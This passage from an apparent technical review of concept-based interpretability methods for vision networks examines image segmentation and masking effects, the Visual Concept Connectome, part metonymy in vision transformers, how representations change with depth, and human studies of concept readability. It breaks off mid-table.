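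If the analyst cuts the photographs into segments instead, the segments showing fish can cluster together. People and water form separate clusters, so the clusters don't include the fact that the person was holding the fish. The analyst could still recover that link by checking which segments came from the same photographs.

In a late layer, the activation at a position over a fish can also depend on the hands beside it, so cutting out the segment alone doesn't remove the influence of its surroundings. Kowal and colleagues therefore blank everything outside the segment and pass it through the network again. If segments of road processed this way form a cluster, they share something about the road itself. This is how a background can appear as a separate concept.

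But a segment may contain both an object and its setting. For "tow truck", Kowal and colleagues found a concept they call "wheel on the road" in the middle layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network, and for "church", a church roof with sky behind it. Their method draws the segment borders from the network's activations, and in the last ResNet-50 layer they analysed, the average segment covers 48% of the picture. Segments from ACE, which cuts by colour, cover about 2%. Blanking hides a combination only when the cut has separated its parts, and a large segment is much more likely to keep an object with its surroundings.

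Kowal and colleagues set the missing pixels to zero, which is black, and this may also affect the result. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out regions pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and interferes with the network's use of what remains. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compared ways of blanking segments on ResNet-50. Black disturbed the predictions more than ImageNet's average grey did, and layer masking, which the paper introduces, disturbed them least. Both papers measured predictions, so the effect on clusters is less certain, but a black surround could plausibly move an activation from one cluster to another.

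With vision transformers, an analyst can leave out the unwanted patches altogether. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this substantially reduced the problem. The missing patches can still reveal the object, though, because a truck-shaped hole in a road shows the truck's outline. Bersch and colleagues avoided this by filling the holes.

### Tow trucks and a tricycle

Kowal and colleagues used their segments to compare how ResNet-50 and MViT, a vision transformer, represent "tow truck" in their last two layers. More than half of ResNet-50's concepts mainly showed background, compared with one of MViT's. In VGG16, the last layer had one concept for the trucks and another for their surroundings, including roads, trees, people and the car being towed. Both concepts strongly influenced the label.

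This comparison is too limited to show that convolutional networks rely on backgrounds and transformers on objects. It covers one class, and the share of concepts is a poor measure of their influence. ResNet-50 averaged only about eight concepts per label in these two layers, so one or two more could decide whether background makes up half. The results of Bersch and colleagues don't fit such a division either. Among their 35 networks, accuracy on backgrounds without objects was highest for BEiT, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. It was lower for CLIP and for the convolutional networks other than ConvNeXt.

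Kowal and colleagues also used their concepts to investigate mistakes, such as ResNet-50 labelling a photograph of a tricycle "rickshaw". They cut the photograph into segments and checked whether each was closer to a tricycle concept or a rickshaw concept. The wheel and handlebar matched tricycle concepts, but most segments, including the background and a collapsible hood, matched rickshaw concepts. They add that the photograph lacked other usual tricycle concepts, such as children.

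The hood is part of the tricycle rather than its context, and it looks like part of a rickshaw. The background and the missing children are context, and the children's absence may have made "tricycle" less likely. Kowal and colleagues write that the hood and background concepts "may cause the error", and the evidence supports no stronger claim. To find out which mattered, an experimenter would have to remove the hood and change the background separately. In a second example, the network labelled a church "vault", apparently because of the area around its door.

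### A person who fades from the deep clusters

The angler persists in late layers, but a woman in the car photograph from Boubekki and colleagues seems to disappear. She shared one of five clusters with the wheels unless the clustering included shallower layers. With fewer clusters, the method mostly split the picture into foreground and background and included her in one of them.

Boubekki and colleagues describe this as reassuring, because STL-10 has no label for people and a classifier trained on it doesn't need to single her out. Algorithms that follow edges in the pixels did separate out parts of her, which could mislead someone trying to explain the label "car".

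The missing label is a weak explanation on its own. ImageNet has no general label for people either, but Hohman and colleagues found channels for people and hands in an ImageNet classifier. People were useful for recognising tench, but may be less useful for telling cars from the other nine classes in STL-10. Whether an accompanying object stays visible would then depend on what it predicts in the training photographs rather than on whether it has a label.

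The photograph shows that the woman becomes harder to separate in deep layers, but the reason may have nothing to do with her importance. The last grid of ResNet-18 has only seven by seven positions for a 224-pixel image, so a narrow figure may never fill one. With only five clusters, k-means may also have had larger differences to separate. Nobody erased the woman to see whether the "car" score changed, so the photograph does not show that the network ignores her.

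### What a part's activation represents

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that an activation located on one part of an object in a vision transformer can't be assumed to mainly represent that part. So even if the members of a cluster all lie on birds' heads, the label "head" may be wrong. The term *metonymy* comes from language, where a part or an associated thing can stand for the whole, as "the crown" stands for a monarchy.

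Their test uses photographs in which people have listed the features of each part, such as the shape of a bird's bill or the colour of its wings. They divide the bird into regions, average the activations in each region, and train a linear classifier to predict every feature from one region at a time. If the head's activations represent only the head, they should predict the bill much better than the wing's activations do. The *part specificity* is the difference

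$$\mathrm{PS} = \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{right part}} - \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{other parts}}$$

where mAP, the mean average precision, is a measure of how accurately the classifier finds the images with each feature.

A small difference could arise even if no information has spread between parts. A bird with a blue head often has blue wings, so the wing alone would help to predict the head's colour. In the ordinary version of the test, *late masking*, the whole picture passes through the network before the activations are divided by region. Aniraj and colleagues repeat the test with *early masking*, which in every layer stops patches from attending to anything outside their own region. Any success with the wrong part must then come from real correlations in the photographs.

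The table gives part specificity, multiplied by 100, for birds and faces. DINOv3 is a successor to DINOv2, and MAE is a network trained to fill in hidden patches.

| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 26.6 |
| DINOv2 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| CLIP | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 27.2 |
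| MAE | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 24.1 |

With late masking, the wrong part of the face predicts a feature almost as well as the right one. The effect is clearest for faces because features such as wearing a hat and smiling are largely unrelated. For birds, early masking increases the specificity much less, and for MAE hardly at all, probably because the colours of different parts are correlated.

The same problem affects medical images. Aniraj and colleagues checked whether the region of a chest X-ray that most strongly predicted a disease overlapped with the area radiologists had marked. For RAD DINO, a network trained on such X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. An activation from healthy tissue can therefore be the strongest predictor of disease elsewhere in the image.

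These results affect how to interpret a cluster named after a part, such as "head". If the whole photograph passed through the network first, as in the superpixel method, the name describes where the activations lie. The activations may have clustered because the heads look alike or because the whole birds do. Blanking out the rest of the bird beforehand would prevent the wings from affecting the activations, but could introduce artefacts. The analyst could also repaint the wings and check whether the head's activation stays in the same cluster.

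The linear classifiers show only that each part's activation contains information about the whole object, and the network may make little use of it. The experiments also concern parts of one object, not separate objects that appear together. But Aniraj and colleagues cite related work on *object coupling*, in which the representations of two objects become entangled because they often occur together. A tench and the hands holding it may well be coupled in this way, so even a cluster whose members all lie on the fish may partly represent the angler.

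## How the concepts change with depth

The usual account of an image classifier is that it builds complex concepts from simple ones, with edges and colours in the early layers, textures and parts in the middle, and objects near the output. This account has at least three premises, any of which can be true without the others: later activations depend on more of the image, early layers sort images by low-level properties such as colour, and late layers discard those properties.

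### How much of the image later activations depend on

In a convolutional network, the first premise holds by design, because every layer widens the receptive field. In a vision transformer, every layer can use the whole image, but Raghu and colleagues found that the typical attention distance still grows with depth.

Kowal and colleagues' Visual Concept Connectome seems to offer further evidence, because its image segments get larger with depth in all four networks for which the paper lists sizes. The table gives the average segment size as a percentage of the image.

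| Network | First layer analysed | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| VGG16 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 15.5 | 46.8 |
| MViT | 7.5 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 50.1 |
| Vision transformer (Base) | 10.0 | 24.4 | 35.8 | 54.1 |

However, much of this growth comes from the way the method cuts up the pictures.

### The three steps of the Visual Concept Connectome

A connectome describes how a network represents one class, such as "tow truck". It is a graph whose nodes are concepts at several layers and whose links estimate how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one. Kowal and colleagues build it from 50 photographs of the class:

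1. *Cut the photographs into segments.* The method starts at the last chosen layer and groups the positions in each photograph's activation grid. It then divides each of these segments again, using the activations of the next earlier layer, and continues down to the earliest one. At each cut, the silhouette method picks the number of pieces by comparing how close each position is to its own group and to the nearest other group.
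2. *Group the segments into concepts.* At each layer, the method blacks out everything outside a segment, passes the result through the network and averages each channel over its positions. K-means then sorts the segments into 25 clusters, and the method drops the small ones.
3. *Link the concepts.* For each pair of concepts at different layers, the method estimates whether adding more of the earlier concept would bring activations closer to the later concept's centroid.

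Because of the first step, every early segment lies inside a later one. Each layer can only divide the segments it receives, so the average segment can't get larger towards the early layers, whatever the network has learned. In the two transformers, segments grow more than fivefold with depth, even though the receptive field is the full width of the image at every layer. Longer attention might explain some of this, but the nesting would have produced growth anyway. Segmenting each layer independently would be a better test.

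### How the links work

The third step adapts TCAV, which measures how a concept affects a class score. Kowal and colleagues replace the class score with the distance to a later centroid. As in TCAV, they first find the direction *v* that separates the earlier concept's segments from random images. Then they take each segment *x* of the later concept and compute

$$S(x) = -\nabla_z \lVert f(z) - q \rVert_2 \cdot v$$

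*z* is the segment's activation at the earlier layer, *f* stands for the layers in between, and *q* is the later concept's centroid. The gradient ∇ gives the change in *z* that would increase the distance fastest, so *S* is positive if a small step along *v* brings the later activation closer to the centroid. The weight of the link is the share of the later concept's segments for which *S* is positive. The published formula leaves out the minus sign, which contradicts the paper's own description, and the published pseudocode counts only values above 1. The method repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and discards links that don't differ reliably from 0.5.

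In the first layers of VGG16's connectome for "tow truck", concepts for oriented patterns and for brown feed into one for green and brown oriented patterns. In the middle layers, wheels and patches of asphalt feed into "wheel on the road". In a connectome of the classifier GoogLeNet for "jay", colours and bird parts in an early layer feed into bird parts, branches and leaves, which then feed into whole birds. These examples fit the simple-to-complex account well, but they are only a few displayed paths.

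The weights are harder to interpret than they appear in the examples. In a hypothetical network, a later layer has a single channel that averages an earlier wheel channel and an earlier asphalt channel. The "wheel on the road" concept has four segments, with values of 3, 3, 5 and 5 in the later channel, so its centroid is 4. Slightly increasing the wheel channel's activation raises all four values, which moves the first two segments towards the centroid and the last two away from it. The link from the wheel concept to "wheel on the road" therefore gets a weight of 0.5, the value expected from an irrelevant concept, even though the wheel channel makes up half of the average.

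The same thing can happen with many channels. A centroid is the average of its members, so their differences from it cancel out, and a step in one direction will tend to move some members closer to it and others further away. Real layers aren't linear, so the weights may still be informative. Kowal and colleagues also found that concepts with stronger average paths to the class label tended to produce higher scores for that label. But those paths include the final link from the last layer to the label, which they score with ordinary TCAV.

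This change of measure affects one of their conclusions, that late concepts have stronger links. In the four-layer connectomes of ResNet-50, the average weights were 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48 for the first three layers and 0.92 for the last, which is where the measure changes. The pattern also varied between networks when the team analysed every layer, with average weights falling in VGG16's later layers and staying fairly constant in MViT.

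Links can also come from co-occurrence. Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, cluster the activations at individual positions with Gaussian mixtures, which describe each cluster by a centre and a spread. An earlier cluster *t* helps to explain a later cluster *s* if it often appears inside the receptive field of *s*. The score is

$$Q_{t,s}\,\log\frac{P(t \mid s)}{P(t)}$$

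where $Q_{t,s}$ counts how often *t* appears there, $P(t \mid s)$ is its frequency there and $P(t)$ is its frequency overall. If asphalt fills 30% of the positions beneath "wheel on the road" but 10% of positions in general, the logarithm is about 1.1. This method has no trouble with the invented wheel example, but it can't tell whether the later layer uses the asphalt or the two simply appear together.

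### From about 20 concepts to two

Kowal and colleagues counted the concepts at every layer of VGG16, MViT and MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, and averaged the counts over ten classes. In all three networks, the count peaked at around 20 concepts per class 30 to 40% of the way through, then fell to about two in the final layer. These two concepts usually separated the object from its background. The team attributes the decline to a shift from general-purpose features in the early layers, such as colours and textures, to a few features specific to the class.

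The method would produce part of this decline by itself. It can never find more than 25 concepts at a layer, so a peak of 20 is close to the ceiling. The minimum size for keeping a cluster also depends on depth. It is

$$Y = -102 + \frac{217}{1 + e^{-0.0004\,t}}$$

where *t* is presumably the number of segments at the layer. The published segment sizes for ResNet-50 allow a rough estimate of how this rule works. If the average segment covers 4.2% of a photograph, there are about 24 segments per photograph, or 1,190 in total.

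| ResNet-50 layer | Segments (estimate) | Average cluster before pruning | Minimum size to keep | Concepts reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,190 | 48 | 32 | 10.4 |
| Second | 420 | 17 | 16 | 8.0 |
| Third | 209 | 8 | 11 | 5.1 |
| Last | 104 | 4 | 9 | 3.0 |

In the first layer, an average cluster is large enough to keep, but in the last it is less than half the required size. The number of clusters kept would therefore tend to fall even if the activations were equally varied at both depths. The size rule doesn't force the number down to three, though, because 104 segments could fill 11 clusters of nine, so some of the decline may reflect less varied activations.

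The division into object and background also results partly from the first step. A segment size of 48% means that the method cuts most photographs into about two pieces at the last layer. If those pieces are a truck and a road, the method will probably form clusters of trucks and clusters of roads. The choice of layers also affects the number of segments, because each later layer in the analysis adds a round of cutting before the method reaches the early ones. The same early layer could therefore have more segments in a connectome of all layers than in one of four.

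Comparing networks at the same depth avoids some of these problems. Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary versions of ResNet-50 and VGG16 with versions trained using SimCLR or Stylized ImageNet. SimCLR trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, including copies with changed colours. Stylized ImageNet contains pictures whose textures have been replaced. Both methods produced fewer low-level concepts, probably because colour and texture had become less reliable clues.

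Training on captions made less difference. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 had 11.1, 7.5, 5.7 and 2.4 concepts at the four layers, close to the ImageNet version's counts.

### Why NAPs finds few early clusters

Bäuerle and colleagues grouped whole images by their neural activation patterns (NAPs). They found that early layers generally produced fewer clusters than late layers, and that the early layers' clusters were harder to interpret.

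NAPs groups whole photographs from many classes, whereas the connectome groups regions from photographs of one class. In NAPs, an early cluster forms only when several photographs have a similar overall mixture of colours and lines. In the connectome, smaller similarities are enough. Two photographs of tow trucks may have little in common overall, but both probably contain patches of grey road, and patches are often simple enough to match closely.

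If this is the reason, NAPs should find clear clusters in early layers when the images are simple. They did so in a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds. In the first layer, Bäuerle and colleagues found separate clusters for 1s that leaned left, leaned right or stood upright.

The clustering algorithms also contribute to the disagreement, because HDBSCAN, unlike k-means, depends on gaps between crowded areas. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, found that early layers may not have such gaps. He estimated how densely ImageNet photographs are packed around each photograph's activation:

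$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N V_i}$$

where *N* is the number of photographs and $V_i$ is the volume of a ball around photograph *i* that just reaches its *k*th-nearest neighbour. He then looked for peaks in the density that were too high to be chance. In ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, the density had a single peak at layer 34.

A layer with a single peak can still be ordered. Suppose a layer arranges 1,000 photographs evenly from the coolest colours to the warmest. Neighbouring photographs then have similar colours, but there are no gaps between groups. HDBSCAN would have no basis for separating them, while k-means with *K* = 25 would cut the line into 25 slices of about 40 photographs. A person might call the slices "blue", "bluish grey" and so on, and they would look like separate concepts. The connectome's counts for early layers could partly reflect such slices, so neither method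 gives the true number of concepts there.

### Neighbouring images in four networks

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared four large networks by looking at each image's nearest neighbours, which avoids the need to count clusters. Two were classifiers trained on ImageNet labels: a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The others were DINOv2, trained without labels, and iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel of a picture.

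The researchers measured three low-level properties in about 2,000 photographs: the share of pixels that lie on edges, the balance of red and blue (colour warmth), and how much the changes in brightness vary across the picture (texture complexity). For each property, they selected the 100 photographs with the highest values, the 100 with the lowest and 100 from the middle. This gave nine groups, and a photograph could belong to more than one. They then checked how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it.

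The figure was above 48% in the early layers of all four networks, compared with the 15.2% expected from random neighbours. These results support the second premise for both architectures and all three kinds of training, but the groups are crude. Colour warmth describes only part of a palette, and the texture measure separates smooth pictures from rough ones but doesn't distinguish scales from knitting. In some early layers, more than half of the neighbours may have shared none of the nine groups.

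The networks differed more in their late layers, where the figure fell considerably in ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In iGPT, it rose to 51% in the middle layers before declining slightly. When Mahaut and Baroni separated the three properties, they found that iGPT's early layers relied mainly on colour and that the rise came from edges and texture. DINOv2 stayed within five percentage points of its starting level for each property until the late layers.

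The researchers tested whether neighbouring pictures had similar meanings, using photographs that several people had named. They compared each of 50 photographs with its ten nearest neighbours, dividing the number of names the two pictures shared by the number of different names given to either. If people called one picture "dog" and "puppy" and another "dog" and "animal", the score would be one third. The scores rose with depth in every network except iGPT, where they were low throughout and highest in the middle.

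| Network | Early layers sort by low-level properties | Late layers sort by low-level properties | Late layers sort by meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT classifier | Yes | Much less | Yes |
| ConvNeXt classifier | Yes | Much less | Yes |
| DINOv2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| iGPT | Yes, mainly colour | Yes | Little |

The models' training objectives may explain this. A classifier only has to produce the right label, which usually doesn't depend on whether a dog stands on grass or floorboards. iGPT has to predict pixels, so it needs colour and texture information right up to the output. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that DINOv2's training rewards distinctions finer than object categories. But size could matter too, because DINOv2 and iGPT each have more than a billion weights, at least three times as many as either classifier. A fair comparison would use models with the same architecture and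 size but different training.

Mahaut and Baroni write that the two supervised classifiers discard low-level information. Their test supports only the weaker claim that low-level properties have less influence on which images are neighbours. Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers that could still recognise colours from activations throughout their networks. The third premise holds for the two supervised classifiers only if "discard" means "stop sorting images by", and even in that sense it fails for DINOv2 and iGPT.

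### Gradual and abrupt changes

The simple-to-complex account also suggests steady progress from one layer to the next. Mahaut and Baroni tested this with a measure called information imbalance. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour at layer *A* and looked up that neighbour's rank at layer *B*. The imbalance is

$$\text{imbalance from } A \text{ to } B = \frac{2 \times \text{average rank at } B}{N}$$

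where *N* is the number of images. It is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours stay the same and about 1 if the order at *B* is random with respect to *A*. With the 10,000 images they used, an imbalance of 0.4 means that the nearest neighbour at *A* ranks about 2,000th at *B* on average.

Layers at similar relative depths in different networks tended to be the most similar, so the networks share a rough order. In ViT and DINOv2, the representation changed gradually with depth. All the layers of iGPT were much alike, with imbalances of 0.15 or less.

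ConvNeXt changed irregularly with depth. The imbalance between its middle layer and layer 5 was about 0.2, then rose to 0.3 at layer 6 and fell below 0.2 at layer 7. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained to detect single ImageNet classes was similarly irregular. For pizza, it reached 100% early on, fell to 50% for several layers and then repeatedly jumped back up. Each classifier had few test images, so individual jumps may be noise, but the imbalance stayed irregular when Mahaut and Baroni used more images. They suggest that convolution's small windows cause the irregularity. But two networks with a similar design and different training changed more smoothly, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

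In ResNet-152, Doimo found that most of the change happened in a few layers near the output. There was a single peak at layer 34 and two at layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. In a vision transformer, the peaks began to form in the middle layers and developed more gradually. In iGPT, the peaks never matched ImageNet's categories, but images close together in the middle layers often belonged to the same class, which agrees with the neighbour study.

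### Broad and narrow categories

In ResNet-152, the broad division into animals and objects came before the narrow classes. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), gives a different picture of DINOv2. They trained 40 sparse autoencoders, one on the class token at each layer. To test whether a direction represents a broad category, they found the ImageNet classes that activate it and the smallest category in the WordNet dictionary that contains them all. The direction's *coverage* is

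$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes that activate the direction}}{\text{ImageNet classes in the category}}$$

At layer 24, most directions responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven kinds of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that the category contains 59 classes. By layer 36, there were 90 directions that responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including those for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays.

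These complete broad categories became common after single-class directions had appeared, the opposite order from ResNet-152. The results don't strictly conflict, because a density peak describes where whole activations lie, while an autoencoder direction is only one component of an activation. DINOv2 was also trained without labels. Still, it doesn't seem safe to assume that either broad or narrow concepts generally appear first.

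A single outlier can also sharply lower coverage. If a direction responds to every whale and one teapot, the smallest category containing them includes most of ImageNet, so coverage falls almost to zero. Some early directions may therefore have low coverage even though they represent broad categories imperfectly.

Olson and colleagues found almost no information in the class token at the early layers. Their autoencoders could rebuild it with very few active directions, and a linear classifier could not use it to identify the class. This is little evidence about early concepts in the rest of the network. The class token starts out identical for every image and acquires information only through attention, while the patches contain the picture from the start, so an early layer could represent colours and edges in its patches even when its class token holds almost no information.

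### Whether low-level information returns in CLIP

The third premise would fail in a more surprising way if a network lost low-level information and later recovered it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* that this happens in a 12-layer CLIP transformer. They used brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. The scans measure blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in small volumes called voxels. The early visual cortex responds mainly to properties such as edges, while other areas respond to faces, bodies, scenes, words or food.

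The team trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer, again mostly on the class token, and matched every voxel to the direction whose responses to the photographs were most similar to its own. In the five transformers they compared, lower layers generally matched the early visual cortex best and higher layers matched the more specialised areas, in line with the usual account.

They then used the matches to map each layer's average activation onto the brain. In CLIP, the areas for low-level properties were active in the early layers, less active in the middle and active again at the end, alongside areas for scenes and bodies. Mao and colleagues conclude that the network turns low-level information into meaning and later reconstructs some of the low-level information. They suggest that the connections carrying each layer's activations forward make this possible.

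The maps are weak evidence for such a return. A direction can have a high average over many photographs because it responds equally to all of them, and the average then gives no information about any particular photograph. The matches were also loose, with an average similarity of 0.23 for CLIP on a scale where 1 means identical responses. The class token may contain little in the early layers, so the rise and fall could partly reflect when information reaches that token.

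Song and colleagues found that images rebuilt from a CLIP network became less accurate between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the network. This fits the proposed loss, but they did not test the final layers, where the return would occur. A direct test would be to train linear classifiers to recover colour warmth and edge density at every layer, once from the patches and once from the class token.

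The last layers of other networks in the brain comparison contained more low-level information than the usual account predicts. The last layer of SAM, a network trained to outline objects, matched the early visual cortex, which makes sense because outlining depends on exact edges. In both SAM and MAE, some last-layer directions responded to low-level properties even though they were matched to brain areas for bodies, scenes and words.

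## Whether people can read the concepts

A readable concept is one that people describe alike and recognise in new images. It can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so researchers measure them separately. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, use three measures:

- *Agreement*: how similar the descriptions are that different people write for the same concept.
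- *Plausibility*: how well a description fits the images that represent the concept.
- *Localizability*: how well people can predict where the concept appears in a new image.

How much people agree when describing a concept doesn't reliably show whether they can find it in a new picture. Suppose a direction responds to the grass under dogs, and nine photographs of dogs on lawns represent it. Everyone who sees them writes "dog", which fits all nine pictures, but in a new photograph they will point to the dog, where the direction isn't active. Conversely, three people may call a surface "speckled", "gravelly" and "like granite", and then all point to the same part of a new picture.

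People's confidence in their answers has to be measured separately. The people who wrote "dog" would probably be very confident.

### Naming channels at five depths

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared human judgements across the layers of AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise scenes. For each channel, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of those regions.

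Some phrases came from people who had described the channels in an earlier study, and others from Network Dissection's fixed vocabulary. Bau and colleagues called a channel interpretable if raters accepted the human description. For interpretable channels only, they asked a second group about the human description and checked how often raters accepted Network Dissection's automatic label.

| Layer | Interpretable channels | Human description accepted by second group (%) | Automatic label accepted (%) |
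| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82 | 37 |
| Second | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76 | 56 |
| Third | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83 | 54 |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82 | 59 |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91 | 71 |

Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than on the shapes and textures of lower layers. The second group's acceptance was clearly higher for the fifth layer than for the three before it, but it didn't rise steadily with depth, since the first layer did as well as the third and fourth. With only 57 channels, the first layer's 82% is uncertain by about ten points either way, so its true rate may not be lower than the fifth layer's 91%.

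Accepting someone else's phrase is also easier than coming up with the same one, so the test measures plausibility more than agreement. For one channel in the fourth layer, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and the human description was "horizontal lines". A rater could reasonably accept both for a set of zebra crossings, although only "horizontal lines" predicts a response to window blinds.

### Naming clusters

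Bäuerle and colleagues removed the layer names and labels from four of their figures and asked eight machine-learning practitioners to give the image clusters short titles. They report high agreement. For a series of clusters that ended in a species of butterfly, most participants wrote "animals that can fly" or "winged animals", then "butterflies", then "yellow butterfly". For a cluster of upright handwritten 1s, participants gave titles like "straight line" or "straight one".

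Whether those last two titles agree depends on how the name will be used. Someone who read "straight line" would expect a picture of a lamp post to join the cluster, but someone who read "straight one" wouldn't. The researchers had also chosen these clusters to illustrate their paper, so the clusters were probably clearer than most. Bäuerle and colleagues call the study small and informal, and warn that people can agree on a concept that doesn't reflect what the network responds to.

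In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) clustered the channels in the last convolutional layer of two networks that distinguish cats from dogs, ResNet-18 and VGG16. They brightened the parts of each photograph that mattered most to a cluster. Eleven computer experts and 13 people from outside computing looked at 16 photographs for each of 12 clusters and said which part of the animal was bright.

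For each cluster, one or two of the 13 possible body parts received most of the votes, usually the eyes or the muzzle. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers. But the part often depended on the animal. One VGG16 cluster highlighted the eyes of cats and the muzzles and paws of dogs, so people could agree on what they saw without finding a single concept that covered it. The question also asked for a body part, so people couldn't give an answer such as "dark colours".

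A name can also suit a cluster as a whole without suiting many of its members. In a separate task, 12 people looked at individual photographs, ten from each cluster, and labelled the bright region in each. For the five VGG16 clusters in this task, the most common label applied to between 40% and 70% of the photographs.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also tested whether these displays help people spot a poor network. They trained a second ResNet-18 on only 100 photographs, all of dark cats or beige dogs. In each of eight comparisons, the 24 participants chose the network that seemed to highlight only the parts that matter for telling cats from dogs. They chose the normal network 77% of the time. Its votes ranged from all 24 in one comparison to only 14 in another, a number that guessing could easily produce.

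### Matching images to a concept

Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, compared their method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), with CRAFT using a matching test, which doesn't require people to find words for the concepts. ABC uses the network's activations to decide where to crop images, whereas CRAFT crops them at random.

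Each question showed one example image and three groups of five images, and participants chose the group that best represented the same concept. They earned one point for choosing only the right group, and half a point for choosing it along with one wrong group. Random choices would score about 33% on average, whether people picked one group or two. The team excluded one participant out of 217, who had scored below that level.

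| Participants | ABC (%) | CRAFT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 142 machine-learning experts | 95.3 | 69.4 |
| 74 others | 94.1 | 69.3 |
| All 216 | 94.9 | 69.3 |

People clearly recognised concepts from both methods, and expertise made no real difference. It's harder to say how much more readable ABC's concepts are, because the score depends on the wrong groups as well as the right one. ABC discards concepts whose examples the network represents too differently and merges near-duplicates, which left 4 to 12 concepts per class. CRAFT used its default of 10, and Bianchi and colleagues note that some of these overlapped. Near-duplicates do make an explanation worse, but a participant who sees two similar groups of rooster combs may understand the concept and still choose the wrong group.

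All the concepts came from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, ResNet50 or InceptionV3, so this study doesn't compare depths either.

### Answering correctly without useful examples

People can also succeed at a matching test by ruling out the wrong answer. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used such a test to compare nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that barely activated it. They chose which of two new images would also activate the channel strongly. The share of correct answers was the channel's interpretability score.

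Colin and colleagues repeated this test for two of the networks, but replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the channel's ranking, at about place 25,000 out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what the channel responds to, so participants should have got about 50% right, but they got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, given 2,480 answers for ResNet-50 and 1,840 for ViT-B/32.

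This is possible because of the images that barely activate the channel. If they all show corn, a participant can correctly reject the new image with corn in it without having any idea what the channel responds to.

This matters for comparisons because the advantage differed between the networks. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's score without useful examples, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve because it started from 60%. It gained 57.5% of the points still available and the transformer gained 56.9%, so by that measure they are practically tied. The control experiment shows that the original three-point difference is unreliable, but not that the transformer is more readable.

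### Pointing and describing in six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers using two tasks that had no wrong options to eliminate. Two of the models, one Small and one Base, were trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were Base-sized foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the final patch activations of each network. They then selected the three directions that contributed most to a classifier's prediction for each of 559 ImageNet photographs from different categories. Many directions came up more than once, which left between 545 and 1,305 distinct directions per network.

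In both tasks, participants saw one synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the direction, with a heatmap for each photograph showing where the direction is active. In the pointing task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the concept to appear. In the describing task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

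A click scores well if it lands on a bright part of the new photograph's heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are darker than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share that are darker than the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[6pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 80% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel brighter than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one brighter than 40% of them scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average brightness always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as the chance level. But random clicks average 0.5 only if half the pixels are below average, and in this example they average 0.35. Random clicks therefore score lower on average when a direction is active in one small spot than when it is spread out.

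The team measured plausibility by using CLIP to compare each description with crops around the most active region of the nine photographs. They measured agreement by using the language model MPNet to compare the descriptions that different people wrote for the same direction. The table gives the medians for localizability, plausibility and agreement, and the average confidence.

| Network | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
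| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
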